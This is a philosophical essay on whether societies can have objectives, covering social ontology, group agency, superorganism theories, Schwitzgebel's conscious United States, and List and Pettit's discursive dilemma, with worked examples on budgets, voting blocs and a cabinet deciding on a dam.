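# Whether a society has an objective, and why collective aims are hard to state

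## The question and its terms

People often talk about a society as if it were a single being with a goal. Politicians say what the nation wants, and critics complain that a society values growth more than health. Whether such statements can be literally true is a question in social ontology, the branch of philosophy that studies what groups, institutions and states are and how they depend on the individuals in them. Economists and political scientists approach the same question by asking how many people's wishes could be combined into one ranking of policies.

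A government might announce that its country's goal is prosperity for all, then give most of the new money in that year's budget to middle-income households and very little to the poorest. Some citizens want lower taxes, some want better hospitals, and some want no change. One could identify the society's objective with the announcement, the pattern of spending, or some average of what the citizens want. One could also argue that the objective is none of these, because a decent society would put the poorest first regardless of what its ministers announce or its voters prefer.

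### Society, state, government, people

Collective aims are hard to state partly because people use "society" interchangeably with "state", "government" and "the people". Here, a society means the people who live under common institutions, together with those institutions, which include courts, tax offices, schools, firms, churches, markets and families. The state is only the organised body that makes and enforces law in the society's name. A government is the group that holds the state's highest offices at a given time, and "the people" are the society's members considered individually.

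Public debt shows why this matters. If a finance minister borrows 50 billion for the state and then loses an election, the state still owes the money. The former minister does not, and bondholders cannot collect it from individual citizens. Churches and firms are not parties to the loan either, though their taxes may help repay it. So "they owe 50 billion" is true of the state but false of the others. Similarly, "the country wants to cut pensions" may be true of a cabinet but false of most of the people who live under it.

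In "Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated", chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes distinguishes sharply between the people and the state. He defines a person as someone whose words or actions are taken either as his own or as representing another's, and he calls the second kind an artificial person. A multitude becomes one person only when every member authorises the same representative, and its unity is "the unity of the representer, not the unity of the represented". On this account, the state's decision binds each citizen as if he had made it himself, but it doesn't show that the citizens wanted the same thing. Hobbes also allows that a rector may act in the name of a church, or an overseer in the name of a bridge. Since a bridge has no wishes, the fact that someone speaks for a thing is poor evidence that it has aims.

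### What counts as an objective

An objective is a consistent ranking of outcomes, including how much of one good to give up for another. It requires a preference ranking, which ranks one of any two outcomes above the other, or ranks them equally. A preference ranking can't run in a circle, so if A ranks above B and B above C, A must rank above C. In a circle, no choice could be justified, because every option would have another ranked above it.

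A utility function expresses such a ranking in numbers, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For a plain ranking only the order counts, so the numbers 3, 2 and 1 describe the same preferences over three outcomes as 100, 7 and 0. Anyone with a consistent ranking of a finite set of outcomes can write it down as a utility function. The numbers record the ranking and need not measure anything the person feels.

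A list of good things falls short of this. Take "good pensions and good schools", and suppose that we can score each from 0 to 10, writing pensions first. Anyone who accepts the list will put (5, 5) above (4, 4), which has less of both. But the list gives no way to compare (6, 4) with (4, 6). Two ministers could sign it and still rank those outcomes in opposite ways:

- One uses the function 2p + s, where p is the score for pensions and s the score for schools. She gets 16 for (6, 4) and 14 for (4, 6), and would give up two points of schools for one of pensions.
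- The other uses p + 2s. He gets 14 and 16, and would give up two points of pensions for one of schools.

The rate of exchange need not be constant, since most people would give up less of a good as it became scarcer. Even an extreme rule like "pensions first, whatever happens to schools" settles how to choose between the two. But nobody can tell from "prosperity for all" whose prosperity should be reduced when money runs short.

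### Four things that "what a society optimises for" can mean

To optimise is to pick the highest-ranked of the available outcomes. People who talk about "what a society optimises for" therefore assume a ranking, and they mean at least four different things by the phrase.

They may mean a declared aim, an aim that a group publicly states as its own, such as "prosperity for all" in a government's programme. Declared aims are easy to find, but they usually come as lists, so most are not yet objectives in the strict sense.

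People who speak of a society's objective may mean a revealed objective, which is the ranking of outcomes that would make the group's actual conduct the best choice open to it. Suppose ministers could have sent a sum to poor households at no extra cost, but sent it to middle-income households instead. Their conduct fits a ranking that gives middle-income households more weight. Economists have used this method to infer such rankings from the tax plans of Dutch political parties. Conduct can fit a ranking even if no one involved ever held it.

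An aggregate objective is a ranking for a whole group, computed by a rule from its members' rankings. A town uses such a rule when it holds a referendum on building a swimming pool and treats the majority's answer as the town's. The result depends on the rule as well as on the citizens. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule based on rankings alone can meet all of a short list of conditions that seem reasonable.

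Finally, people may mean the aim that a society ought to have. The American sociologist Lester Ward, in *Sociology and Psychology* (1896), held that the ethical end is "to secure the maximum absolute enjoyment". If he was right, a society ought to pursue that end even if no minister has declared it, no budget serves it and no majority wants it. Jean-Jacques Rousseau's general will, which aims at the common good, also belongs at least partly in this category.

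In many political disputes, people compare one of these with another. A critic who calls the budget in the opening case hypocritical is comparing the government's revealed objective with its declared aim. If the critic calls it undemocratic, the comparison is between the revealed objective and an aggregate one, and the criticism could be right even if the government had never promised anything.

### The society as one being, from Hobbes to Durkheim

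All this would be simpler if a society were a single being with its own wants. Hobbes gave a famous version of this idea in the *Introduction* to *Leviathan*. He reasons that life is only a motion of limbs, so a watch has a kind of artificial life, and people can go further and build an artificial man, the state. Sovereignty is his soul, magistrates are his joints, reward and punishment are his nerves, and the laws are his "artificiall Reason and Will". Sedition makes him ill and civil war kills him. His business is the people's safety. But natural men made the artificial one for their own protection, so the purpose is theirs rather than the state's, much as the purpose of a watch belongs to the people who wanted to know the time. Hobbes is also describing a state, which the terms above distinguish from a society.

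The English philosopher Herbert Spencer, in *Principles of Sociology*, applied the comparison to society as a whole, using living bodies instead of machines as his model. He first answers the objection that "society" is only a name for many individuals, like a lecturer's audience, which vanishes when the lecture ends. Spencer replies that the relations among a society's members last, and that lasting relations are what turn a heap of stones, bricks and wood into a house. He then argues that societies and organisms both grow, and that as they grow, their parts become unlike, take on different functions and come to depend on one another. If miners stop work, for example, ironworkers soon have to stop too. The whole also outlives its parts, as when a firm still trades under its founder's name after all its employees have changed.

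Spencer, the best-known champion of the idea that society is an organism, denies that society has a good of its own. In a higher animal, feeling is concentrated in the nervous system, and the other organs serve that system's welfare. In a society, every member can be happy or miserable, and no central organ feels on behalf of the rest. Spencer argues that since there is "no social sensorium", the welfare of the whole apart from its members "is not an end to be sought". The likenesses he finds between societies and organisms are good evidence that societies are organised. We can predict from ironworkers' dependence on miners that the effects of a strike will spread, but we can't work out from it what the two groups are aiming at together, or whether they are aiming at anything.

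Spencer's early critics attacked his comparison of government to a nervous system. In an essay of 1860 he had compared Parliament to the brain and described its job as "averaging the interests of the various classes", which amounts to computing an aggregate objective. The biologist T. H. Huxley replied in a lecture of 1871 that the brain rules the other organs "with a rod of iron" rather than averaging their interests, and that if the body were a model for politics, it would support far more government than Huxley himself wanted. Ward, in *Outlines of Sociology* (1898), quotes both men at length and calls Huxley's objection unanswerable. He thought societies resemble animals in how much their parts differ, but hardly at all in how far one centre controls them. The organisms he found as loosely governed as a society were colonies of single cells joined by threads of protoplasm, and he concluded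 that society is "a very low form of organism".

Spencer and Ward drew different conclusions from the missing centre. Spencer thought its absence was permanent and gave a lasting reason never to sacrifice citizens to the state. Ward thought that societies might develop a centre devoted to the welfare of the whole, and he attributed the common dread of that prospect to "crude prejudices". His own formula for society's aim, "the object of Society is Effort", helps less than it seems to. It appears in the 1896 paper just after he admits that he personifies Nature and Evolution for convenience, and he explains it by saying that society benefits from human exertion, which it could do without aiming at effort.

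The French sociologist Émile Durkheim, in *Rules of the Sociological Method* (1895), keeps the idea of society as a distinct whole but drops most of the talk of purpose. Just as lifeless molecules combine to form a living cell, he argues, people in association think and act differently from how they would alone. He calls the result a collective consciousness, and adds in a footnote that it need not have "a separate personal existence". He prefers "function" to "purpose" because he thinks social institutions do not generally exist for the useful results they produce. One of his examples is the rule that a man's marriage to the mother establishes his rights over her children. The rule protected the father's property rights in Roman law and chiefly the children's rights in the French law of Durkheim's day, though its wording had hardly changed. Such cases make it harder to infer a society's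 aims from the effects of its institutions.

Durkheim also argues, less convincingly, that if people's purposes steered social development, customs would vary without limit, whereas the same marriage ceremonies turn up among peoples far apart. But people with similar needs and only a few workable options might well arrive at the same customs on purpose.

Max Weber took the opposite side and explained social facts through the attitudes of individuals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Collective Intentionality* (2013), later theories have had to avoid both extremes. The entry also covers R. G. Collingwood, who described a society in *The New Leviathan* (1942) as "nothing over and above its members", with no will but theirs. His model was a few people who say "We will sail this boat". A boat's crew is a society under this model, but it is unclear whether a country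 of strangers is one.

### A windfall and three blocs

An invented country can illustrate these ideas. It has nine million adult citizens, divided into three equal blocs. The state has received a windfall of 10 billion, and the law requires the whole sum to go to a single use: pensions, schools or a reserve fund for bad years. Everyone within a bloc ranks the three uses in the same order.

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
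|---|---|---|---|
| Older citizens | Pensions | Schools | Reserve fund |
| Parents | Schools | Reserve fund | Pensions |
| Savers | Reserve fund | Pensions | Schools |

The older citizens want their grandchildren to have good schools, and doubt they will live to see the reserve fund used. The parents think their children may one day need the fund. The savers have no children, but they have ageing mothers and fathers. Each citizen's ranking is complete and has no cycles, so every citizen has an objective for the windfall.

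The government's programme promises "security for every generation", and supporters of all three uses quote it. Ten years ago an earlier government spent a smaller windfall on pensions. In *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, Hobbes proposes that when an assembly is divided, the noes should cancel the ayes and the votes left over should count as the voice of the whole. He had in mind questions with two answers, but here there are three possible uses, and each is the first choice of exactly three million people. The finance minister has to fund one of them, and she would like to tell parliament that she is spending the money as the society wants.

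## When a system has a goal, and when it is intelligent

For the minister's claim to be literally true, her country would have to be able to want something. A thing can end up in the same place repeatedly without wanting to be there. A marble in a bowl rolls towards the bottom, but if a ridge stops it halfway, it stays there. A dog trying to get into the kitchen will try the other door if it finds one closed. Philosophers of agency have tried to say what the dog has that the marble lacks, and whether groups ever have it too.

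### A robot in a kitchen

The philosopher Philip Pettit (2014), in *How to Tell if a Group is an Agent*, explains agency by imagining a simple robot. It has wheels, a camera and a lever, and whenever a bottle falls over in the kitchen, it rolls up and sets the bottle upright. The robot has a goal, which is to keep the bottles upright. It also has representations, which are internal states that change with the position of the bottles and guide its movements. If it mistakes a rolling pin for a bottle and tries to stand the pin on end, its goal and its false representation together explain what it does.

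A robot that sets one bottle upright gives only weak evidence that it has the goal of keeping bottles upright, since a lucky nudge could have done the same. Pettit therefore asks whether the behavior still achieves the goal when conditions change. We can vary the situation by hiding the bottle behind a chair or knocking over two at once, and we can vary the robot itself, for example by replacing its camera with sonar. If the bottles still end up standing, we can learn from "it moved because a bottle fell" what the robot would have done if its motor currents had been different, which we can't learn from a list of those currents. A robot can have the goal and still fail in some conditions, such as darkness, since no agent succeeds everywhere.

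Suppose that someone in the next room watches through the camera and steers the robot by remote control. The robot still passes every test we run in the kitchen, because the operator corrects for whatever we change, but the goal and the representations are the operator's. This is why Pettit excludes systems that someone has rigged from outside and requires the pattern to come from the system's own organisation. Programming a robot in advance doesn't count as rigging, because the robot makes the corrections itself.

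The exclusion is harder to apply to countries. A dictator who directs every ministry can make a country look purposeful, although the purposes may be entirely his. But he is a member of the society, so he isn't outside it the way the operator is outside the robot.

### Goals as good predictions

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett has a less demanding test for whether something has a goal. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its makers intended, as we do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online introduction, quotes his instructions for doing this. We work out what the thing ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will do whatever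 serves those wants in light of those beliefs. Chess players do this when they expect a computer to rescue a threatened queen, though they know nothing about its circuits. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way really has beliefs and goals, and there is no further inner fact to look for.

With enough information, Dennett's test agrees with Pettit's view and attributes the remote-controlled robot's goal to its operator. The two seem to disagree because "it wants the bottles upright" predicts the robot's movements well. But someone who knew about the operator could predict them better by predicting what she would do, and would expect the bottles to stay on the floor during her lunch break.

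Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, a paper on the goals of AI systems, follow Dennett in calling something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. They include firms, universities and governments. They accept that the boundary is fluid, since a robot may be an agent while it is working and a piece of metal when its owner recycles it. Having a goal in this sense is much easier than having an objective. One of their examples is a government that pursues its citizens' safety and well-being. This description helps to predict that the government will respond to an epidemic, but, like "good pensions and good schools", it lists aims without ranking them.

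### Why intelligence presupposes a goal

A system can have a goal and be hopeless at reaching it. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two computer scientists, proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, defined as a rule for choosing actions based on everything it has observed so far. The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simpler environments count for more.

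Suppose there were only two environments, one with a program of 2 bits and the other with a program of 5. Their weights would be 1/4 and 1/32. An agent that scored 0.8 in the simple environment and 0.4 in the complex one would get 0.2 + 0.0125, or 0.2125. An agent with those scores reversed would get 0.125. Nobody can use the full formula as a practical test, because no program can compute K for every environment. The goal enters the formula through V, because every V is a sum of rewards and the environments specify what earns a reward before the agent does anything.

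The same is true when people rank societies by intelligence. Suppose one country doubles its national income in twenty years while life expectancy stays flat, and its neighbour adds six years to life expectancy while income stays flat. We can't say which has been more intelligent until we know what they were trying to do. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) similarly argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that definitions of human-level AI always depend on assumptions about which goals are worthwhile. They cite OpenAI's charter, which defines general intelligence by "economically valuable work" and so, in their view, treats other work as less valuable.

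### What the group experiments measured

Psychologists have measured the intelligence of small groups by setting the groups' goals for them. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers summarise this pattern as a general factor called g. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for an equivalent in groups by testing 699 people in two studies.

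In the first of two studies, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements together and negotiating over limited resources. Each group then played draughts against a computer. One factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores across the earlier tasks, and the next largest for only 18%. A group's score on the main factor correlated at 0.52 with its success at draughts, while the average intelligence of its members correlated at only 0.19. The second study found similar results with 152 groups of two to five members, using more tasks and a final design problem in place of draughts. Groups also did better when their members were good at reading emotions and shared the talking more evenly.

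Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson disputed this in a comment published in 2017. They re-examined the published data and concluded that a general factor explained little of the variation on many of the individual tasks. They also warned that a few groups making no effort on any task could cause scores to correlate across tasks for reasons unrelated to ability. Christoph Riedl and colleagues then pooled data from 22 studies, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, in *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (2021). They again found a general factor, and how well members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. The larger sample makes a fluke less likely, but the study isn't an independent check because Woolley was one of the researchers.

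Even a solid correlation doesn't establish the cause. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues explain that factor analysis, the statistical method behind these results, can show that one common cause would fit the scores, but it can't rule out other causes that would fit equally well. We also can't learn much from the experiments about what groups want, because the researchers chose every task. They measured how well a group plays draughts when told to, but the same people might have preferred to do something else.

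### A thermostat, an ant colony, a bond market and a society

A thermostat set to 20 degrees has a target, a sensor that registers the room's temperature, a part that compares the two and a switch that turns on the heating. These are the four things that William Powers, an American control theorist, required for control. If someone opens a window, the thermostat compensates. Its owner chose the target, but unlike the remote-controlled robot, it makes the corrections itself. It only just comes close to meeting Pettit's conditions, because it registers a single quantity and a candle beside the sensor can mislead it. By Dennett's test it also has a goal, but a trivial one, because the rule "it switches on below 20 degrees" predicts its behaviour as well as attributing a goal to it does. On Legg and Hutter's scale it would score very low, because few environments reward an agent for keeping a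 room at 20 degrees.

An ant colony does much better. If a stone blocks one trail, the ants soon find another, and when foragers die, others take their place. Together, the chemical trails change with the position of the food and guide where the ants go, so they are at least something like a shared representation, even though no single ant has a map. Heylighen and Campbell (1995), in *Selection of Organization at the Social Level*, count ant nests among the clear-cut systems, along with cells and molecules, and find human organisations fuzzier. They ask, for example, whether an employee is still part of the firm while he watches television at home.

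Whether a bond market has a goal depends on which goal we have in mind. In *The Global Superorganism*, the Belgian systems theorist Francis Heylighen (2007) argues that a market is a control system with no one in control. Its goal is to match supply to demand, the price reflects the gap between them, and producers respond by making more or less. In the bond market, if a government borrows more than investors want to lend at the current interest rate, the rate rises until someone buys the bonds. This pattern is fairly robust, since it continues when a large investor leaves or when software replaces human traders. But commentators who say that the bond market wants the government to cut spending are attributing a different goal to it. Suppose the central bank buys the bonds and keeps interest rates low while the spending continues. If the market had that goal, we would expect it to try another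 way of forcing cuts, but most traders would just buy something else.

A whole society also has some robust patterns, but robustness alone is weak evidence of a goal. When a flood closes a road, lorries take another route and the shops stay full. This doesn't show that the society has the goal of feeding itself, since each grocer may only want to make a living. Heylighen and Campbell describe a forest in which every tree grows taller to escape its neighbours' shade. All the trees end up with about as much light as before, and the wind can blow them down more easily. If a storm felled the tallest, the others would probably grow to fill the gap, so the forest's height is quite robust. Yet the forest isn't trying to be tall. Pettit's explanation would be that nothing in the forest represents its height and steers the trees accordingly.

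Suppose that in the country with the windfall, parliament gives the 10 billion to pensions and a court strikes down the law. If the country had the goal of better pensions, we would expect it to look for another legal way to fund them. But the parents would see a new chance to get the money for schools, the savers would see one for the reserve fund, and either group might succeed. If either did, assuming that the country had the goal of better pensions would have led us to a poor prediction, and the country would have failed Dennett's test as well as Pettit's.

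### When a colony counts as one maximiser

Biologists have stated more precisely when it makes sense to treat many creatures as one. Darwin argued that natural selection makes organisms look as if they were trying to maximise their fitness, which is roughly their success in leaving descendants. In *Capturing the superorganism* (2009), Gardner and Grafen asked when the same is true of groups. They treated the group as an agent, its characteristics as the agent's strategy and its fitness as the quantity to maximise. They found that selection between groups can justify treating a group this way only in special circumstances.

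The difficulty is that selection within groups can favour a trait that makes the group less productive. Suppose colony A has ten helpers, which leave 100 offspring. Colony B has five helpers, which leave 30, and five shirkers, which live off the helpers' work and leave 50. Colony B leaves only 80 offspring in total, but across both colonies shirkers rise from 25% of the parents (5 of 20) to about 28% of the offspring (50 of 180). If each colony contained only one type, shirkers could not gain at their own colony's expense, and selection would favour whichever colony left more offspring.

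According to Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group adaptation, formal darwinism and contextual analysis*, Gardner and Grafen concluded that only groups of clones and, to a lesser extent, groups in which something represses reproductive competition qualify as adaptive units. Gardner and Grafen add that policing can't be a group adaptation, since a colony that needs it still has conflict to suppress. Okasha and Paternotte re-examine this condition and argue that whether a group qualifies depends partly on how one understands the link between selection and optimisation. Twyman and Gardner (2025), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, point out that the earlier work left out class structure, such as the division between queens and workers, and extend the theory to insect colonies that have it.

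No human society meets the condition, because its members aren't clones and some have more children than others. Laws on marriage and inheritance may limit reproductive competition, but they don't end it. A monastery that enforces celibacy comes closest, but it has no offspring and has to recruit from outside, so it has no group fitness to maximise. Heylighen and Campbell conclude that human societies are only weakly integrated, because the people who cooperate in them are also rivals. They examine four things that hold such societies together, which are mutual monitoring, conscience, law and markets. All four can make people act more in the group's interest without making them agree on what that interest is.

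Even a society that met the condition would be maximising its descendants, which is not what people usually mean by a society's objective. The condition is useful for politics by analogy, because a group resembles a single maximiser when its members have nothing to gain from steering it towards different goals. In the windfall country, the police could keep the three blocs from fighting, but the blocs would still rank pensions, schools and the reserve fund differently.

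One could even argue that a society must fail the test. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that a population of AI programs counts as a society only if its members have objectives they can pursue even against the system as a whole, and that it is otherwise closer to a hive mind. If the same is true of people, a country whose citizens could never want anything contrary to the common goal would no longer be a society.

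### Heylighen's global superorganism

Heylighen still thinks the idea of society as a superorganism is worth defending. He starts with a definition from the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who described a living system as a network of processes that keeps producing its own components, as a cell remakes its molecules. A living system doesn't have to reproduce, and Heylighen points out that a childless aunt is still alive. He then counts people and their artefacts as the components of society. People produce people with the help of artefacts, and people and machines produce more artefacts, so society appears to produce its own components.

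The definition also requires closure, meaning that the system must produce all its own components. No country does this, since they all import goods, knowledge and people. Heylighen concludes that only global society truly qualifies. Global society doesn't make its own boundary, as a cell makes its membrane. But he argues that the atmosphere and the Earth's crust can serve as its boundary, just as a hermit crab can live in a shell it didn't grow.

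Next, Heylighen looks in society for the functions that keep an organism alive. Mines and wells take in raw materials, refineries digest them, transport networks circulate them, and sewers and chimneys remove waste. In society's nervous system, reporters and researchers act as senses, libraries serve as memory, and governments, markets and voters make decisions. Spencer made similar comparisons, but Heylighen adds an account of control. Organisms keep important variables, such as body temperature, close to a preferred level. The market does the same for the supply of goods, so global society has both an organism's parts and its way of regulating itself.

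The weakest step in the argument is from regulation to a single goal for the whole society. Heylighen bases his account of control on the work of Powers, who denied that there was any control at the social level. According to Heylighen and Campbell, Powers thought that individuals may try to influence one another, but that no collective system has a unified goal or common perceptions. Heylighen could reply that the market loop is real whether or not Powers recognised it. But a loop that matches the supply of bread to demand has a goal only for bread, and that demand depends on what consumers want and can pay for. Even thousands of such loops don't produce a society-wide ranking of bread against schools.

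Heylighen is fairly modest about his conclusion. He asks how useful it is to model society as an organism, rather than whether it strictly is one, which is close to Dennett's stance. He also compares human society to sponges and slime moulds, whose cells can survive alone, and presents a global consensus about values as a prediction for the coming decades. If we accept everything else he says, the superorganism's overall goal is to maintain its own organisation. A world can do that with generous pensions and poor schools, or with meagre pensions and good schools. The argument establishes even less about a single country, because by his criterion a country isn't an organism.

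### Schwitzgebel's conscious United States

The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, defends a stranger conclusion. He argues that materialists, who think that everything about the mind depends on how matter is organised, should accept that a country probably has experiences of its own, over and above those of its citizens. His argument goes roughly as follows:

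1. If materialism is true, people are conscious because their matter has the right organisation.
2. Rabbits are conscious, so the organisation needn't be very sophisticated.
3. Aliens who talked and behaved much like us would be conscious too, even if their bodies were nothing like ours.
4. Some such aliens could be scattered in space or consist of smaller animals, and it would be mere prejudice to deny them consciousness for that reason.
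5. So a group can be conscious, and it needn't be cleverer than a rabbit.
6. The United States has the features that materialists usually consider important, at least as much as a rabbit has them.

He supports the claim about scattered or composite aliens with two invented species. The "supersquids" have a thousand detachable limbs that think together by exchanging light signals while they roam the sea. The "antheads" look like woolly mammoths, but each has ten million insects in its head and hump instead of a brain. Antheads learn our language, join our companies and enjoy Shakespeare, although no single insect understands a word.

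For the United States, he begins with the amount of information its people exchange. A brain has about 10^11 neurons with some 10^3 connections each, or 10^14 connections in all. The country has about 3 × 10^8 people, each with some 10^8 light-sensitive cells in the eye. If only one three-hundredth of what those cells receive counts as information from other people, that also comes to 10^14. He admits that quantity isn't enough, since a huge download isn't conscious, and adds that the country is "a goal-directed entity, flexibly self-protecting and self-preserving". Its army goes around mountains, its Census Bureau counts its people, and it invades, threatens and makes peace with other countries.

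Three philosophers sent Schwitzgebel objections. Fred Dretske held that a conscious being's representations can't depend on the conscious states of others, and he thought the country's do. Schwitzgebel answers that citizens are parts of the country, unlike someone who reads a thermometer from outside. Dennett, despite his generous view of goals, thought it misleading to call something so unlike a human being conscious. David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing the idea, that the country's abilities might come mostly from those of individual people and only a little from the way they interact. Schwitzgebel replies that much of the work in a brain may also happen inside its subsystems, which then share their results. He may well be right, but Chalmers's suggestion also applies to goals. When the army avoids the mountain, its officers can see the mountain and want to avoid it, whereas an anthead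 can have an opinion about *Hamlet* that none of its insects has.

François Kammerer developed a related objection in 2015, which Schwitzgebel quotes in his reply. Kammerer holds that a larger thing isn't conscious if it acts as if it were only because some of its parts consciously think about it and must do so to play their roles. This rules out the United States, since an ambassador, for example, has to think about the country in order to represent it. An anthead could still be conscious, because the insects that make it up never think about it. The principle also seems right for a car and its driver, which avoid obstacles together even though only the driver has experiences.

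Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, gives three answers. One is that the principle may not exclude what he means by "the United States", which is something like the residents together with their computers and other artefacts. Other people may think of the United States as the government, the nation or the land.

His second answer concerns Leo, an imaginary man who manages video from part of an ocean trench for a conscious group. Leo at first knows nothing about the group, then learns about it but carries on as before. On Wednesday he is depressed and keeps working only because he thinks of what the group would lose. By Thursday he feels better. On one reading of Kammerer's principle, the group stops seeing that part of the trench on Wednesday and sees it again on Thursday, though its behaviour hasn't changed. Kammerer could require Leo's thought to be necessary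 in a stronger sense, but then hardly any group would fail the test.

Finally, Schwitzgebel doubts that the principle has any independent justification. Kammerer appeals to simplicity, saying we shouldn't attribute consciousness to a group if its members' mental states already explain what it does. But what cells do arguably explains what people do, and we don't conclude that people have no experiences. Explanations about groups can also be simpler, as when we say that an army landed at a certain beach because it offered the clearest route to the capital, rather than describing every soldier's motives.

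The case of Leo is a serious problem for Kammerer's exact wording, but it doesn't show that countries are conscious. In *What it might be like to be a group agent*, Kramer notes that other theorists, including the philosopher Christian List, also reject group consciousness, although many accept that groups can be agents. Schwitzgebel himself isn't sure whether he has offered a reason to believe the United States is conscious, a challenge to materialists to explain why it isn't, or a reason to distrust general theories of mind.

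None of this would give the country an objective. Rabbits may well be conscious, but nobody supposes that a rabbit has a complete ranking of outcomes. A company could follow a strict rule for trading profit against risk without feeling anything. Most of Schwitzgebel's examples of goal-directed conduct, such as invasions, embargoes and resolutions of Congress, are acts of the state. The goals may therefore belong to the state alone, and not to the entity he thinks may be conscious, which includes every resident.

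Even if a country had experiences and wants of its own, they might differ from those of all its citizens. Schwitzgebel declines to guess even what a country would feel when enforcing an embargo. The finance minister couldn't ask her country what to do with the 10 billion, because only citizens could answer for it, and they would have their own views about pensions.

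## Organised groups as agents

Some groups have to settle their members' disagreements. A cabinet has to decide whether to build a dam, and a party has to publish a single programme. Such groups hold votes, keep minutes and assign jobs. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that this kind of organisation can turn a group into a group agent, an agent in its own right whose views may differ from its members'. Their argument starts from a fault in majority voting.

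### Three ministers and a dam

Suppose that three ministers are deciding whether to build a dam. They all agree that the state should build it if the flood risk is serious and a dam would work, and should otherwise leave the river alone. They vote as follows:

| Minister | Is the flood risk serious? | Would a dam work? | Should the state build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
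| Transport | Yes | No | No |
| Farming | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

All three ministers are consistent. The transport minister fears the floods but expects the dam to fail, and the farming minister trusts the dam but thinks the forecasts exaggerate. Yet the cabinet has accepted both reasons, which its members consider sufficient together, and rejected the dam. This can happen because a different pair of ministers makes up the majority on each question.

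Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) repeats the scholars' example of three judges who must find a defendant liable if and only if he had a valid contract and broke it. If the judges split as the ministers did, the defendant wins when the court counts votes on liability, but loses when it counts votes on the contract and the breach separately. List and Pettit call this a discursive dilemma, because it can arise whenever people reason together about connected questions. If the group follows the majority on every question, it may contradict itself, and avoiding that may mean overruling a majority.

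A group may even have to overrule all its members. In another of their examples, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these conditions, so all three vote against the sacrifice, even though each condition has a two-to-one majority.

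### List and Pettit's theorem

One might blame majority voting and look for a better rule. List and Pettit prove that no rule of a very broad kind would do better. Their theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate claims, such as "the risk is serious" and "a dam would work", along with the claim that both are true and its denial. No rule for turning the members' judgments into the group's judgments can meet all six of these conditions:

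- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of views the members might hold, provided that each member's own views are complete, consistent and deductively closed, as explained below.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if members swap views with one another, so it matters how many people accept a claim but not who they are.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a claim depends only on the members' judgments on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.
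- Completeness: the group accepts either each claim or its denial.
- Consistency: the group never accepts both a claim and its denial.
- Deductive closure: the group accepts whatever follows logically from the claims it accepts.

The ministers' votes supply most of the proof. Exactly two ministers support each of three claims: that the risk is serious, that a dam would work, and that the first two claims are not both true. Anonymity means it can't matter which two ministers support a claim, and systematicity means it can't matter which claim they support, so the rule must accept all three claims or reject all three.

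If the rule accepts that the risk is serious, that a dam would work, and that these are not both true, deductive closure makes the cabinet accept that the first two claims are both true, which contradicts the third. If the rule rejects all three, completeness makes the cabinet accept that the first two are both true. It then follows that the risk is serious, which the cabinet has rejected.

List extends the proof to larger odd-numbered groups by adding people in pairs. One member of each pair accepts both claims and the other rejects both, so the three claims always have equal support. For even-numbered groups, he supposes that half the members think both claims are true and half deny it. Under the rule, the group must then accept both of these opposite views or neither.

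Most people would want a fair vote to meet universal domain and anonymity. Systematicity is easier to question, and List and Pettit admit that it is demanding, since it forbids a group from treating reasons differently from conclusions. The theorem resembles Arrow's theorem, but Arrow's is about rankings of options rather than yes-or-no judgments on connected questions.

### Ways out, and what they cost

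The cabinet could vote only on the premises, which are the flood risk and whether a dam would work, and let those answers determine whether to build it. It would then build the dam, though two of the three ministers oppose it. This procedure gives up systematicity, because the ministers no longer vote on the conclusion itself. They must also agree on what counts as a premise. A minister who is certain the dam would be a mistake might reason backwards and conclude that it wouldn't work.

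Alternatively, earlier decisions could bind later ones. This suits organisations that decide connected questions months apart. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to increase defence spending. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If the party has also ruled out borrowing, its earlier votes commit it to the cuts, even if most members would now vote against them.

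Under this rule, the order of business can determine the outcome. The ministers would reach a different set of views depending on which question they left until last:

| Question left until last | What majorities have already decided | What the cabinet must then accept |
|---|---|---|
| Should the state build the dam? | The risk is serious, and a dam would work | The state should build the dam |
| Would a dam work? | The risk is serious, and the state shouldn't build | A dam wouldn't work |
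| Is the flood risk serious? | A dam would work, and the state shouldn't build | The risk isn't serious |

In each case, two of the three ministers reject the view that the cabinet must accept. Whoever writes the agenda can therefore choose which majority loses. *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (Townsend, 2013) quotes a further objection to the rule from Pettit. When a person's beliefs imply something she can't accept, it may be more rational to give up one of those beliefs than to accept the implication. A group that can't reopen its earlier decisions doesn't have that option.

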